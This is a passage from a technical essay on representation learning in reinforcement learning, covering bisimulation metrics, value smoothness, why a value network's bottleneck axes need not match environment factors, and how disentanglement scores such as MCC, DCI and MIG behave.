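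Ferns and colleagues also proved a bound on differences in the optimal value V*. With the scaling used here, it is

|V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s, t)

The bound follows from comparing the same action in both states. The immediate rewards differ by at most the first term inside the brackets. If the bound already holds for the next states, their discounted expected values differ by at most the second term. The proof starts from an estimate of zero and repeats this step.

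The bound can be very loose. In the corridor, if stepping left from the first cell leaves the agent where it is, the bisimulation distance between two different cells is the sum of their values, while the gap in value is the difference. The last two cells have values of 1 and 0.9, so the gap is 0.1 and the distance is 1.9. Stepping right gives a reward of 1 immediately from one cell and a step later from the other. The metric adds these two differences in reward, which partly cancel in the value gap. The last cell is closer to the first cell, at a distance of 1.656, than to its neighbour. An encoder that reproduced these distances exactly would satisfy the bound without arranging the cells in order.

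A "lax" version of the metric allows a different action in each of the two states being compared. Zurek and colleagues describe it as a game in which one player picks a state and an action to expose a difference, and the other picks the best matching action in the other state. An Acrobot arm swung to the left is at distance 0 from its mirror image, even though their joint angles have opposite signs, because any future from one state can be matched from the other by reversing the torque.

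These metrics became training objectives for deep networks in Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*. For pairs of states, their encoder minimises

( ‖h(s) − h(t)‖₁ − |r(s) − r(t)| − γ · W₂ )²

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between entries, and W₂ is a Wasserstein distance between the next representations that a learned model predicts. They tested it on simulated robots with natural videos playing in the background, and it was substantially more robust to such distractions than methods that reconstruct the image. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) describes the same basic approach, fitting distances between representations to a policy's bisimulation metric.

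Zhang and colleagues point out that the metric has "no direct dependence on the state space", but it still affects which variables the representation keeps. They prove that grouping bisimilar states keeps the variables that causally influence current and future reward, so a driving agent can discard the clouds and keep the direction of the road. This connects the representation to environment factors only as a set, because the loss compares one distance per pair of states and has no term that assigns a variable to an axis.

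### Training on similar values

*SAVGO* (Orfanoudakis and Vergara, 2026) uses values alone to shape a joint representation of states and actions. It divides the gap between two action-values (Q) by a running scale β and caps the result at 1 to get Δ. In the simplest setting, the cosine of the angle between the two representations should equal 1 − 2Δ. State-action pairs with equal Q should therefore point in the same direction, and pairs whose Q differs by β or more should point in opposite directions.

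If an encoder met every target exactly, the direction of a representation would depend only on Q. All the directions would lie on a single curve, with Q changing gradually along it. This would be an ideal smooth value map, but the direction would contain no more information about a joint angle than Q does.

This geometry is useful for control. The algorithm samples many candidate actions and gives more weight to those whose representations point in nearly the same direction as the current action's. In Humanoid, it reached an average return of 7,687, compared with 6,330 for the best of four standard algorithms. Freezing the encoder at its random starting weights reduced the return to 6,241. It also hurt performance in HalfCheetah, where one of the standard algorithms beat the full method. The representation was trained only to track value, so better control here isn't evidence that its axes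 can be named.

Viswanath, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Mollified Value Learning*, smooth the value function itself, for agents that learn to reach goals from recorded data. Around each state s they sample nearby states s′ from a normal distribution and average

V(s′, g) − V(s, g) − ‖s′ − s‖

where g is the goal. If the average is positive, they add its square to the loss. The idea is that value measures the cost of the remaining journey, so moving a short distance should not improve it by more than that distance. Adding this loss to their strongest baseline raised the average success rate across 15 simulated tasks from 49% to 55%. On a real robot arm, success in reaching for and grasping an object rose from 2 out of 10 attempts to 8.

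However, the exact average doesn't limit steepness. On a steady slope, neighbours on one side are higher in value by as much as those on the other side are lower, so the differences cancel and only the distance term remains. The loss therefore acts on local dips in value but not on steady slopes, even very steep ones. In practice, the average uses only a few samples, so the cancellation is incomplete.

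In their simulated tasks, Viswanath and colleagues compute distance from the listed state variables, so their method does depend on named factors. It uses the same spread for all of them and combines them into one number. Two positions on either side of a thin wall count as close even if the route between them is long. Viswanath and colleagues acknowledge that this simplification won't suit every environment.

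### Limits set by the number of actions

Tiwari and colleagues studied the states an agent reaches, which could explain why a plot is thin but not why its colours are smooth. Let d_a be the number of action dimensions, such as the number of joints to which a robot applies torque. Their theorem considers the states that an agent can reach within a short time δ of a fixed starting state, using the policies that training produces. Apart from an error of order δ³, these states concentrate around a manifold of dimension at most

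2d_a + 1

however many variables describe the state.

Each action dimension contributes up to two directions, one in which it pushes the state and one for how that push changes as the state moves. The motion that would happen without any action adds one more, for a total of at most 2d_a + 1, where d_a is the number of action dimensions. The count isn't entirely consistent, because the proof sketch gives 2d_a + 2 when the elapsed time varies, and an informal extension to all of training gives 2d_a + 3.

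The theorem needs strong assumptions. The dynamics must be deterministic and smooth, and the state's rate of change must depend linearly on the action. The policy is a two-layer network in the limit of infinite width, simplified so that it is linear in its trained weights. The learning rate shrinks towards zero, and the agent has access to the true gradients of the action-values.

They checked the bound on four simulated robots from the MuJoCo physics engine, using agents with a single hidden layer. The estimated dimension of the visited states stayed below 2d_a + 1 in all four. The bound is 13 for the cheetah, which has six joints. This is a fairly weak test, because a robot that repeats nearly the same stride traces something close to a loop whether or not the theorem applies. The samples also cover whole episodes, while the theorem covers a short time from one state.

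A toy system provides a more direct check. It has one action and 3 to 10 state variables, and some sequence of actions could drive it to any state. Across 1,000 random policies of the type in the theorem, the estimated dimension never exceeded 3, even with 10 state variables.

Acrobot also has one torque, so the corresponding bound would be 3, only one less than its four underlying variables and more than the two dimensions of the plotted bottleneck. The theorem also doesn't cover the standard version, which uses three fixed torques instead of a continuous range. The thin shape in the Acrobot plot therefore needs another explanation, such as a repeated swing or an encoder that discards information. Even where the theorem applies, its directions come from actions and needn't match single variables. For instance, torque at Acrobot's middle joint changes both angular velocities.

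### Smooth estimates of values that jump

The head alone can make the colours smooth, so colouring the states by the discounted reward the agent actually collects from then on would test the encoder better. If this reward also changed gradually across the map, states with similar futures would really be close together.

The true values may not be smooth. Wissmann, Hein and colleagues (2025), in *Is Q-learning an Ill-posed Problem?*, examined CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They held the cart's position, its velocity and the pole's angular velocity at zero, and calculated the true Q at 10,000 pole angles by running the simulator. Neighbouring angles often had very different values, although the simulator and the policy were deterministic. Their neural network instead fitted something close to an average.

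The jumps also appeared under a policy that always pushed left, so a complicated policy is not the cause. One likely reason is that the number of steps before the pole falls is a whole number, so it changes abruptly at certain angles. Networks retrained on identical targets from 100 random starts produced policies that differed widely in performance. Yet CartPole is one of the tasks in which Todorov and Sabatelli found two numbers sufficient. A smooth approximation can evidently be good enough to balance the pole, so a successful agent's smooth map is poor evidence that the true values are smooth.

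Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, explain another way for smoothness to fail. If nearby paths separate by a factor of e^λ per step, they show that the value is Lipschitz when λ < −log γ, so that discounting shrinks the differences faster than the dynamics magnify them. When λ is larger, they can guarantee only

|V(s) − V(t)| ≤ C · ‖s − t‖^α, with α = −log γ / λ

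Because α is below 1, the value can be extremely steep over short distances.

In the paper's one-dimensional example, each step multiplies the state by a constant and caps it at 1 or −1, and the cost of a step is the absolute value of the state. Suppose the constant is 2 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. An agent that starts at exactly 0 stays there and incurs no cost. One that starts a millionth away reaches the cap after 20 steps, and its total discounted cost is about 1.4 out of a maximum of 10. A network with a moderate Lipschitz constant can't reproduce a rise from 0 to 1.4 over so short a distance.

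A network will still train when the value it fits is rough in the state. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) points out that the loss for fitting values is still smooth in the network's weights. However, the fitted values still contain error. *One for All* (2026) reports large jumps in value along an episode of a Meta-World task in which a robot arm picks up and places an object. The trained model's Bellman error was around 10, with values of around 100.

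*CACTO-BIC* (2026) describes jumps in value at the boundaries between regions whose states lead to different locally best solutions. The edge of a cliff can be such a boundary, because a small difference in position determines whether the agent falls.

Suppose an agent in DoorKey stands next to the door, three steps from a goal worth 1, with γ = 0.9. The state's value is 0.81 if the door is open, but about 0.10 if the door is locked and fetching the key takes 20 extra steps. The value jumps even though the two images differ in only a few cells. A head with L = 2.24 can output both values only if their representations are at least 0.32 apart. A good encoder might therefore split the map into two pieces, each with its own smooth gradient. The gap between them would correspond to a factor we can name, whether the door is open, though the gap needn't run along either axis. A worse encoder might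 put both states at the same point, so the head would have to give them the same value. The map would then have no gap and look smoother, but the value would be wrong for at least one of the states.

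## Why smoothness leaves the axes undetermined

Nothing in the training fixes the direction of the gap in the DoorKey map, and every agent with a bottleneck has this kind of freedom. Let g be a smooth, invertible change of coordinates, such as a rotation, a stretch or a swirl. Then for every state

H(h(s)) = (H ∘ g⁻¹)( g(h(s)) )

On the right-hand side, the encoder outputs g(h(s)) instead of h(s). The new head, H ∘ g⁻¹, undoes g and then applies H. All the predicted values stay the same, so the loss does too. The target that a DQN agent trains towards, r + γ · maxₐ Q(s′, a), also stays the same, because the next state's Q-values don't change. If the original encoder was optimal, the new one is too, as long as the network can represent the new head. The new map is also about as smooth as the old one, unless g squeezes points much closer together.

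In CartPole, the axes need not correspond to the environment's variables. The agent has two actions, so the head outputs two Q-values. With k = 2, the encoder could compute those Q-values and the head could pass them on unchanged. The encoder could equally well output their average and difference, from which the head could recover them. Two numbers are therefore enough in principle, although CartPole has four underlying variables (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity). Todorov and Sabatelli's finding that k = 2 was sufficient there doesn't show how many of those variables the agent represents.

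The axes of an optimal encoder can lack meaning for several reasons. The encoder may represent the factors along directions other than the axes (rotation) or along curves that no straight direction follows (warping), or it may map states that differ in a factor to the same point (merging).

### Rotation

The loss is the same for every orientation of the axes, but gradient descent might still end up in some orientations more often than others. Todorov and Sabatelli's proposition about training through a fixed matrix B helps here. Let φ(s) be the features that enter the encoder's last layer and W the weights of that layer, so that h = BᵀWφ. Write A = BᵀW for the combined map from features to bottleneck. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is B times its gradient with respect to A. A gradient step of size η therefore changes A by

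−η BᵀB ∇_A = −η ∇_A

because the columns of B are perpendicular and have length 1. B has dropped out, so A changes exactly as it would if the agent trained it directly.

The following argument is derived from this proposition and is not a published result. Let U be the weights of the head's first layer, which receives h, and let R be a rotation of the k coordinates. Suppose two agents start with the same weights, except that the second has RA in place of A and URᵀ in place of U. Since RᵀR = I, the rotations cancel, and both agents compute the same Q-values. Given the same random numbers, they take the same actions and collect the same data. The second agent's gradients are R∇_A and ∇_U Rᵀ, where ∇_A and ∇_U are the first agent's gradients, so its weights remain RA and URᵀ after any number of steps. The two agents behave identically, but the second agent's map is the first agent's map rotated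 by R.

If the initialisation is equally likely to produce either starting point, every orientation of the finished map is equally likely. This condition holds for A when B points in a uniformly random set of directions, which a QR decomposition of a Gaussian matrix ensures under the usual sign convention. It holds for U if its entries are independent Gaussians with equal variance. The argument doesn't apply to stretching. Doubling h and halving U also leaves the Q-values unchanged, but it doubles the gradient for U and halves the gradient for A, so the two agents would learn differently.

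Some axes will line up with factors by chance. Suppose an agent represents two independent factors along perpendicular directions with equal spread. An axis at an angle α to a factor's direction predicts that factor with an R² of cos²α. If all orientations are equally likely, each axis predicts a different factor with an R² of at least 0.95 in about 29% of training runs, and at least 0.99 in about 13%. Finding aligned axes in a single agent is therefore weak evidence that its training method produces them.

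Real agents break the symmetry in several places, most commonly in the optimiser. Most deep reinforcement learning agents, including Todorov and Sabatelli's Meta-World agents, use Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately. Adam's first step moves every weight with a non-zero gradient by about the learning rate, however large the gradient is. A gradient of (1, 0) gives a step along one coordinate. If we rotate that gradient by 45°, both weights move by the full amount, so the step is 41% longer. Training therefore depends on the orientation, and the proposition no longer holds exactly.

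A fixed random B limits this effect, though. We can produce the rotated starting point by rotating B and leaving the encoder weights unchanged. The encoder then initially receives the same gradients in both runs, so Adam updates it identically. The runs begin to differ only because Adam updates the head's weights U differently.

A nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate of h separately, such as a ReLU, would also break the symmetry, because it cuts off negative values along the axes but not along other directions. A ReLU after the head's first layer doesn't break it, since that layer has already mixed the coordinates. The layer normalisation in the Atari agents subtracts the mean of the k numbers, which singles out the diagonal direction (1, 1, …, 1) by removing all variation along it.

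However, none of these effects aligns an axis with a factor. The diagonal direction does not correspond to anything in an Atari game. Even if training made every encoder unit represent one factor, B would mix the factors together. In the Acrobot agent, each axis is a weighted sum of 128 units, with random weights of typical size 0.09. The encoder could learn to compensate for this mixing, but the loss does not encourage it.

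Rotated factors also occur in practice, outside reinforcement learning. *Disentanglement by Nonlinear ICA* (2020) describes earlier experiments in which an invertible network learned from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The network's internal space contained meaningful variables, but they were rotated away from its axes.

### Warping

A linear probe can undo a rotation, but it can't undo a bend. Suppose an agent moves on a disc of radius 1 with the goal at the centre, and it visits all parts of the disc equally often. Its state is a position (x, y) at distance r from the centre, and its value depends only on r. One possible encoder outputs (x, y) unchanged. Another turns each point around the centre by an angle of 2πr²:

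h₁ = x cos(2πr²) − y sin(2πr²)
h₂ = x sin(2πr²) + y cos(2πr²)

The centre stays fixed, and each point on the edge makes a full turn back to where it started. Points with r² = 1/4 make a quarter turn, and points with r² = 1/2 make a half turn to the opposite side.

A plot coloured by value looks the same for both encoders. Every point keeps its distance from the centre, so the colours don't change. The density doesn't change either, because rotating a thin ring doesn't crowd its points together. The smoothness constant L is also identical.

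A linear probe for x, however, gives very different results. With the first encoder its R² is 1. With the second, the calculation uses the fact that u = r² is uniform between 0 and 1 on a uniform disc. The correlations of x with the two axes are

corr(x, h₁) = 2 ∫₀¹ u cos(2πu) du = 0
corr(x, h₂) = 2 ∫₀¹ u sin(2πu) du = −1/π

The two axes are uncorrelated with each other, so the R² of the best linear probe is the sum of the squares, 1/π², or about 0.10. If the encoder turned the edge twice instead of once, R² would fall to about 0.025, and more turns would bring it as close to 0 as we like. A flexible probe could still recover x perfectly, because

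x = h₁ cos(2π‖h‖²) + h₂ sin(2π‖h‖²)

Colouring the points by best action would reveal a difference between the encoders. If the agent can move up, down, left or right, the best action depends on which side of the goal it is on, so the four actions would form wedges with the first encoder and spiral arms with the second. But a researcher who saw the spirals without knowing x and y would still have to work out which change of coordinates straightens them.

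The disc example generalises. In a plane, states of equal value lie along contours, and an encoder can move points along a contour without changing their value. With k coordinates, the value constrains at most one of them at each point, the one that runs across the contours.

Wang and Jordan proposed in 2021 that an encoder identifies the factors if the range of each axis doesn't depend on the values of the others. Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues used a similar map to give a counterexample in *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning* (2022). They took two factors spread uniformly over a square and swirled the points inside a circle, leaving the rest alone. The swirled coordinates are continuous and invertible, still fill the square uniformly, and satisfy the proposed condition, yet they mix the two factors. Wang and Jordan later added another assumption to their theorem.

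Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, point out that one can make many more such maps by centring a swirl anywhere, letting the angle depend on the radius in any smooth way, and applying one swirl after another. They also prove that for almost any smooth distribution of the factors, some volume-preserving maps mix the factors but leave their distribution unchanged. Knowing this distribution therefore doesn't help identify the factors.

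A map that preserves all small distances is much more constrained. Its matrix of partial derivatives must be a rotation or a reflection at every point. Buchholz and colleagues cite a classical theorem that such a map on a connected region must apply the same rotation or reflection everywhere, plus a shift. They compare this to moving a rigid solid, whereas a map that preserves only volume can stir the points like a fluid. So if we knew that an encoder preserved distances between physical states, only the rotation problem would remain. Todorov and Sabatelli mention that random orthogonal projections approximately preserve distances, but this concerns the step from z to h and requires more than two or three dimensions to be accurate. The encoder before the projection can warp the states as much as the training allows.

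The head also limits which warps are harmless. A linear head can undo only linear changes of coordinates and shifts. An Acrobot agent with k = 2 and a linear head would compute its three Q-values as Q = Uh + b. If the two columns of U are independent, we can solve for h, so each axis is a weighted sum of the Q-values plus a constant. The plot would then show the Q-values in coordinates that training doesn't determine. For Acrobot, Todorov and Sabatelli list zero hidden layers in the head but also a feature dimension of 64, so it is unclear whether 64 ReLU units lie between h and the Q-values. If they do, the head can also undo moderate warps.

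### Merging

Every factor is still decodable after a rotation or a warp, but merging states can remove a factor altogether. Suppose an environment has two of the five-cell corridors from earlier, one with red walls and one with blue. The rewards are the same in both, so the correct value of a cell depends only on its distance from the exit. An encoder can therefore map each red cell to the same point as the blue cell at the same distance, which reduces ten states to five points without any error in value. No probe, however flexible, can recover the colour from those points. If the agent visits both corridors equally often, guessing the colour from h will be right half the time on average.

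Another encoder could put the distance on the first axis and the colour on the second, with a head that ignores the second axis. This encoder has the same loss, and the colour can be read perfectly from its second axis. Once the head's weights on that axis are zero, no gradient reaches the encoder through that axis, so the value loss neither strengthens nor removes the colour. Which encoder an agent learns depends on its starting weights and optimiser.

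An encoder trained only to predict V can map two states to the same point even if their futures are quite different. With γ = 0.9, a state whose only reward is 0.81, received immediately, has the same value as one whose only reward is 1, received two steps later. A bisimulation metric would keep these states apart because their immediate rewards differ.

Which states can merge also depends on the heads that share the bottleneck. An Acrobot arm has the same value as its mirror image, so a network that predicts only V could merge the two. If the agent visited both equally often, the best prediction of the first joint angle from h would be zero everywhere, with an R² of 0, although the size of the angle might still be decodable. A DQN agent usually can't merge them, because mirrored states need opposite torques. The same applies to a PPO agent whose policy and value heads share the bottleneck.

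### Four variables through two numbers

Merging is possible but not necessary in these examples, whereas some merging is unavoidable for Acrobot with k = 2. A continuous function can't map a region of four-dimensional space into the plane without sending some distinct points to the same point. Standard network layers are continuous, so this applies to every encoder in the Acrobot experiments.

The proof uses Brouwer's invariance of domain theorem. If a continuous, one-to-one function maps an open region of n-dimensional space into n-dimensional space, its image is also open, meaning that every point in the image is the center of a small n-dimensional ball contained in it. Suppose a continuous encoder mapped an open region of Acrobot's four variables one-to-one into two numbers. Adding two zeros to each output would give a continuous, one-to-one map into four-dimensional space. Its image would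 have to contain a four-dimensional ball, but the last two coordinates of every point in the image are zero, so no such encoder exists.

The merged states needn't be close together. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, every continuous map from the surface of a sphere to the plane sends some pair of opposite points to the same place. If we hold Acrobot's second angular velocity fixed and draw a sphere of radius 1 around an ordinary state in the other three variables, two opposite states on the sphere must share a point on the map, even though they are 2 units apart (in radians and radians per second). Smaller spheres around the state also contain such pairs, so the merging happens at every small scale.

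This argument requires continuity. Interleaving digits packs two numbers into one without losing information, so that 0.12 and 0.34 become 0.1324, but the result jumps as the inputs change. The theorem also doesn't apply to a finite sample. If each of the four variables took only ten values, an encoder could in principle place the 10,000 resulting states at separate points on a 100 × 100 grid. But the encoder would have to be steep and convoluted, and a probe would need a lot of data to reverse the mapping.

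The theorem applies only if the states fill a four-dimensional region, which they may not do if the agent repeats nearly the same swing. But even a two-dimensional surface doesn't always fit into the plane. If both joints could rotate fully and independently and the velocities depended only on the angles, the states would form a torus, which can't be flattened into the plane without overlaps. Mountain Car doesn't have this problem because it has only two variables, and a bottleneck with k = 2 can represent both.

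### Independent axes are not enough

One might try to fix the axes by requiring them to be statistically independent, so that the value of one gives no information about the other. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this requirement to recover hidden factors from mixtures of them. It works if the factors are independent and the mixtures are linear. In the Mountain Car example, the axes p + v and p − v are uncorrelated but not independent, because p + v can equal 2 only when p − v is 0. Requiring independence would rule out this mixture.

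Gaussian factors are the exception. If several independent factors have Gaussian distributions with equal variance, their joint density depends only on the distance from the centre, so every rotation leaves it unchanged. Statisticians encountered this problem decades ago in factor analysis, where they call it factor rotation (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023, *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*). For linear mixtures, the problem disappears if at most one factor is Gaussian.

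When the mixing is nonlinear, independence is no longer enough to identify the factors. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted. When a smooth, invertible function turns independent factors into observations, and the samples are independent of one another, infinitely many other sets of coordinates are also independent, and they can mix the true factors in complicated ways.

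The idea of the proof comes from a construction that Darmois published in the early 1950s. The first coordinate can be any function of the observations. The second is an observation's percentile among all the observations with the same first coordinate. These percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 1 at every value of the first coordinate, so the two coordinates are independent.

For example, suppose position p and velocity v in Mountain Car are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and choose t = p + v as the first coordinate. When t = 0.6, v can be anything from −0.4 to 1. The state with p = 0.5 and v = 0.1 is 36% of the way along this range, and the state with p = 0.1 and v = 0.5 is 64% of the way along. Let u be v's percentile within its range for a given t. Then t and u are independent and together determine p and v exactly, even though t is an even mixture of position and velocity.

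Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) note in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* that this construction produces independent coordinates even if the original factors were not independent. The independence of two axes is therefore no evidence that they correspond to factors.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proves a related theorem. If there are at least two independent factors and their joint distribution has a density, then infinitely many invertible functions f leave that distribution unchanged while making every output depend on every factor almost everywhere. A method that uses only the observations can't distinguish the original factors from the mixed factors that f produces.

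Their proof builds such a function in four steps. The function first replaces each factor with its percentile, which is uniform between 0 and 1, then converts each percentile to the corresponding value of a standard normal distribution. The joint distribution is now the same in every direction, so rotating it leaves it unchanged. The function applies a rotation that mixes all the coordinates, then reverses the first two steps. For Mountain Car with a rotation of 45°, the state with p = 0.5 and v = 0 has percentiles of 0.75 and 0.5, which become 0.674 and 0 on the normal scale. The rotation gives 0.477 and 0.477, and reversing the first two steps gives about 0.37 and 0.37. Over all states, the new coordinates are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, like p and v.

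These theorems don't transfer directly to a value network because they assume independent factors and leave out rewards. Position and velocity, for example, are rarely independent along an agent's path. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result to hold for dependent factors, but their theorem doesn't cover them. For value learning, the identity at the start of this section is the more direct argument, since it includes rewards and needs no assumption about the distribution of states. The theorems also show that adding a loss term for independent axes would not determine the axes on its own.

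The other difference is temporal structure. Hyvärinen, in *Publications*, summarises the 1999 result as showing that the solution is highly non-unique if the data has no temporal structure. An agent's experience does have it, and some methods use it, or other information such as known actions, to recover the factors. A value loss makes little use of temporal structure, because the next state enters the loss only through its predicted value, which doesn't change under g.

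### What real networks tend to learn

A network's architecture, starting weights and optimiser make some optimal solutions far more likely than others, so a freedom that exists in theory may rarely matter in practice. Locatello and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't rule out unsupervised disentanglement on real data, but they say success depends on suitable biases in both the model and the data.

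The objection is persuasive for the full-turn swirl on the disc. Near the edge, the swirl stretches some small distances by a factor of about 12.6, and a head that selects a direction of movement would have to undo this. Networks usually learn gentler functions first, so training probably wouldn't produce such a map. But gentler warps also matter, and it isn't obvious which one a network would learn. The gentlest useful function of Acrobot's sines and cosines might follow the height of the arm's free end rather than either joint angle.

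It is less persuasive for rotation, at least with a fixed random B, because the encoder's tendencies have no fixed relation to the axes. It doesn't help with the merging in Acrobot, which affects every continuous encoder if the states fill all four dimensions.

Some networks do have biases that help determine the axes. A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a few noisy numbers and learns to reconstruct the image from them. Buchholz and colleagues cite several studies in which this training tended to make the numbers affect the image in perpendicular ways, and note that such models often recover meaningful factors. A value network isn't trained to reconstruct images, so it lacks this particular bias.

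Locatello and colleagues tested how reliable these biases are. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images with known factors, using six variants of the variational autoencoder, six strengths of the extra loss term and 50 random seeds for each combination. They scored each model on how well it separated the factors. The choice of variant explained 37% of the variance in the scores on average, and variant and strength together explained 59%. The random seed accounted for the rest, and it often made a model with a poor setting score higher than one with a good setting.

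They also tried to identify the good runs without labels, but reconstruction error and other label-free scores showed no consistent relation to how well a model separated the factors. Choosing settings on one labelled dataset and using them on another matched or beat a random choice only 59% of the time when the scoring method stayed the same, and 55% when it changed too. These were image models rather than reinforcement learning agents, but their training objective was meant to separate factors. Even so, the researchers needed labels for the true factors to tell which runs had succeeded.

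## Scoring axes against known factors

Checking an agent's value manifold requires labels. In small domains, the simulator already stores every joint angle, position and door state, so no one has to label them by hand. A researcher can run a trained agent, record the representation and the factors at several thousand states, and measure how well each axis predicts each factor.

### The matrix of axes and factors

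Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues score each pair of axis and factor separately. They train a small neural network to predict the factor from that axis alone, then compute R² on test data. The scores form a matrix with a row for each axis and a column for each factor. If the encoder identifies the factors and the factors are independent, every row and every column contains a single 1 and is otherwise 0.

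The order of the axes is arbitrary, so the 1s can be anywhere. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing of axes and factors with the highest total R², without listing every possible pairing (3.6 million for ten factors). Reordering the rows puts the paired entries on the diagonal. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues then report the mean of the diagonal, which should be close to 1, and the mean of each row's largest off-diagonal entry, which should be close to 0.

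Neither the diagonal nor the off-diagonal score is enough on its own. An encoder that outputs noise has a perfect off-diagonal score. In DoorKey, the method variant with the lowest off-diagonal score (0.10) also had the lowest diagonal score (0.20), because its axes encoded little about any factor. Even a perfect encoder may have a positive off-diagonal score if the factors depend on each other, as in Taxi, where the passenger moves only when the taxi does.

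Suppose an environment has two independent factors, a and b, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the encoder rotates them by 30°:

h₁ = a cos 30° + b sin 30°
h₂ = −a sin 30° + b cos 30°

The correlation between h₁ and a is cos 30°, and its square is 0.75. Working out the other pairs in the same way gives the matrix

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| h₂ | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The diagonal mean is 0.75 and the off-diagonal mean is 0.25. But a linear probe that receives both axes can compute a = h₁ cos 30° − h₂ sin 30°, and b in a similar way, so its R² is 1 for both. It would also score 1 at any other angle, including the 45° of the evenly mixed Mountain Car axes. Decodability from the whole representation therefore does not measure how well single axes match the factors.

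These entries assume linear regressors. A flexible regressor can't do better if a and b are Gaussian, but it reaches about 0.76 and 0.29 if they are uniform, because an extreme value of h₁ is then possible only when both factors are near the ends of their ranges. Flexible regressors are still better for testing identification, because identification allows an axis to encode a³ instead of a.

A diagonal mean of 0.75 is worse than chance for this kind of code. The matching step always uses the better of the two pairings, so the score at angle α is the larger of cos²α and sin²α, which is never below 0.5. An encoder that represents two factors perfectly but in a random orientation will therefore score 1/2 + 1/π, or about 0.82, on average.

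When there are more factors than axes, the matching leaves some factors out. For Acrobot with k = 2, it pairs the two axes with two of the four raw variables. Averaging over those two pairs would hide that the other two variables have no matching axis, so the whole matrix is worth publishing.

### Single-number scores

Researchers usually summarise such a matrix with a single score, most commonly the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). To compute it, they take the absolute correlation of each axis with each factor, find the best one-to-one matching, and average the matched correlations. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) found 62 papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA at major conferences. Of these, 25 relied on MCC, 9 on R² and 2 on DCI.

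DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, describe the calculation. A probe predicts all K factors from all the axes, and wᵢⱼ is the relative importance of axis i for predicting factor j, scaled so that the importances for each factor add up to 1. Dividing row i by its sum gives shares Pᵢⱼ, and the disentanglement of axis i is one minus their entropy:

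Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ

The score Dᵢ is 1 if axis i matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score D averages the Dᵢ, weighted by each axis's share of the total importance. Completeness applies the same formula to each factor's column, so it measures whether the factor depends on only one axis. Informativeness measures how accurately the probe predicts the factors.

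The mutual information gap (MIG) is based on mutual information, the number of bits that knowing an axis's value reveals about a factor. For each factor, MIG takes the difference between the highest and second-highest mutual information among the axes and divides it by the factor's entropy. The score is the average over all factors. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) estimated mutual information by sorting each axis's values into 20 bins, using 10,000 samples.

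These scores differ widely for the rotated code. The table below gives scores for Gaussian factors, with the absolute weights of a linear probe as importances and 20 equal-width bins for MIG.

| Score | Aligned axes | Rotated by 30° | Rotated by 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean diagonal R² | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| MCC | 1 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| DCI disentanglement | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| MIG | 1 | about 0.2 | 0 |

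At 30°, the axes look nearly aligned by MCC but almost completely mixed by DCI. The DCI score also depends on how importances are computed, and using squared weights would raise it from 0.05 to 0.19.

MCC is a poor choice when factors are correlated. If a and b have a correlation of 0.9, the same 30° encoder has an MCC of 0.94 instead of 0.87, because each axis correlates with both factors regardless of the encoder. Joshi and colleagues prove that the MCC of a linearly mixed code approaches 1 as the correlation approaches 1 or −1. This matters in reinforcement learning because a trained agent's behaviour makes the variables correlated, as when an Acrobot arm keeps repeating nearly the same swing.

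MCC also counts only matched pairs. When Joshi and colleagues built encoders that copied some of ten independent factors and dropped the rest, MCC stayed at 1.0 even when they kept only one. The R² of a probe predicting all ten was close to the fraction of factors kept. An Acrobot encoder that copied the two joint angles and discarded both velocities would thus have a perfect MCC.

MCC can be high by chance when there are too few labelled states. For random axes, it grows at least in proportion to √(2 log m / n), where m is the number of axes and n is the number of samples. Joshi and colleagues measured an MCC of 0.83 for noise with half as many axes as samples. They advise against trusting MCC when m/n is above 0.1. A two-unit bottleneck with 10,000 labelled states is far below that limit, but the 512 units of an Atari encoder with 1,000 labelled frames would exceed it.

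DCI has the opposite bias for mixed codes. Its score falls close to zero under moderate mixing, even when every factor is linearly decodable. The score also depends on how an axis's remaining importance is spread across the other factors. Suppose there are ten factors and one of them accounts for 0.7 of an axis's importance. If a single other factor accounts for the remaining 0.3, Dᵢ is about 0.73. If the nine others split it evenly, Dᵢ falls to 0.45, although most people would find the second axis at least as easy to name. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) objects to entropy for this reason and constructs a representation that meets the paper's criterion for disentanglement but has a DCI score of only 0.6.

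MIG measures whether each factor has one dominant axis, so two factors can share an axis without lowering the score much. But if two axes each hold a clean copy of the same factor, the gap for that factor is 0.

The disagreement also appears in trained models. Locatello and colleagues show two image models that look about equally disentangled when their latent numbers are varied one at a time. The first has the higher MIG score, 0.66 to 0.33, but the lower DCI score, 0.77 to 0.94. They also tested whether settings chosen with one score do well on another. On the same images, the chosen setting matched or beat a random one 82% of the time when it was judged by the score used to choose it, but only 62% of the time when it was judged by a different score.

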